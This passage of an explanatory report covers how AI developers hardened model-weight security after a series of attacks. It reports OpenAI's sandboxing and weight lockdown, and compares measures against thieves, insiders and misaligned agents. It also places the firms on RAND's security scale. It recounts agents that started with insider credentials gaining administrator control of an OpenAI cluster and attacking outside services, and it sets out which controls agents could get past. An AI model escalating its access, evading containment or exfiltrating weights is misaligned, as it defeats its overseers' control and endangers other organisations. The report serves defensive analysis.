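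Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Taking that many people off other work makes the effort more credible than good intentions alone. But the effort did not cover the tests that other organisations ran on Claude, including Irregular's. Cathedral's experience months later fits the same pattern, since Anthropic's own software held out but its suppliers' did not.

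After the July attacks, OpenAI began requiring high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the cluster. This code is not allowed to reach the internet, even through another service. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and is trying to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

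The second layer adds much protection only if it fails independently of the first. If each layer stops 99% of attempts and their failures are independent, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets through. If the same flaw defeats both, 1 in 100 gets through, the same as with one layer. In July, the package service was a shared weakness of this kind.

OpenAI also restricted access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July, it reported that it had stopped all work with that family of models and locked down the weights. Six days later, it found another version still running and shut that down too. It moved the versions it knew about to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys so that the old ones would no longer open the files. As the missed version shows, a developer needs a complete list of its copies before it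 can guard them, and keeping that list is hard because training saves many versions of a model.

### Intruders, insiders and agents

| Measure | Outside intruder | Insider | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Leaves fewer passwords and tokens worth stealing | Leaves fewer people able to copy weights | Leaves fewer credentials to find |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Makes it hard to send weights out | Does the same, but won't stop someone carrying out a storage device | Makes it hard to send weights out or attack other companies |
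| Services that verify each other | Slows movement through the network | Does little if the person's own access is enough | Slows movement, unless the agent can forge credentials |
| Isolated sandboxes | Help only if the break-in starts in one | Do little | Form the main barrier |
| Weights in restricted storage | Help, if the keys are elsewhere | Help against everyone without permission | Help, and also prevent staff from starting a dangerous model by accident |

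Reducing standing access and blocking outbound traffic come closest to working equally well against thieves, insiders and misaligned agents, because neither measure depends on who the attacker is or why they are attacking. Measures that depend on the attacker's motives work against fewer kinds of attacker. Vetting employees and threatening prosecution may deter an insider but have no effect on an agent, and training a model to respect limits does not stop a thief.

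Like an insider, an agent starts inside the company with valid credentials. OpenAI's agents, for example, had a shared login to the package service from the beginning. But an employee who scanned the network and tried thousands of passwords would risk their career, and most would get tired. An agent doesn't have these limits, so a developer has to trust its agents less than its employees, even when they do the same work.

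### How secure the leading developers are

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed a scale for judging this in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of its five security levels describes the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
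5. The top-priority operations of those same organisations.

The scale was designed around human attackers but can be stretched to cover agents. On 19 July, agents that started with an insider's access gained administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI within hours. On that evidence, OpenAI's research environment fell short of level 3, although the storage holding its weights may have been better protected.

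Anthropic's own standards are called AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, which Anthropic described in May 2025, includes measures to protect weights from theft. It covered most attackers, including criminal groups, but not states that specifically targeted the company. That would put it at about level 3 on RAND's scale at best. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still sorted its protections into ASL-2 and ASL-3, which suggests that the company had no higher standard in force two months before it announced Mythos.

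Neither Anthropic, in its August account of its hardening, nor OpenAI, in its technical report, claims to meet a RAND security level. Both companies describe new controls, but their descriptions don't establish whether a capable attacker could get past them. Outside assessments have covered only parts of that question. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings of OpenAI's investigation into the July attacks. Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, which is only one of the protections around its weights. Cathedral's attack was closer to a real attempt on Anthropic, but it lasted only days, while a state could keep trying for years.

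European rules may eventually produce better information. Gardhouse and colleagues say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive cybersecurity measures. But the code is voluntary, and they warn that the EU's approach relies heavily on companies regulating themselves.

States are the most important attackers here because they can pay for years of effort and recruit insiders. The 2025 standard was not designed to stop a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. In its August account, Anthropic did not say whether the hardening since April was enough to change that.
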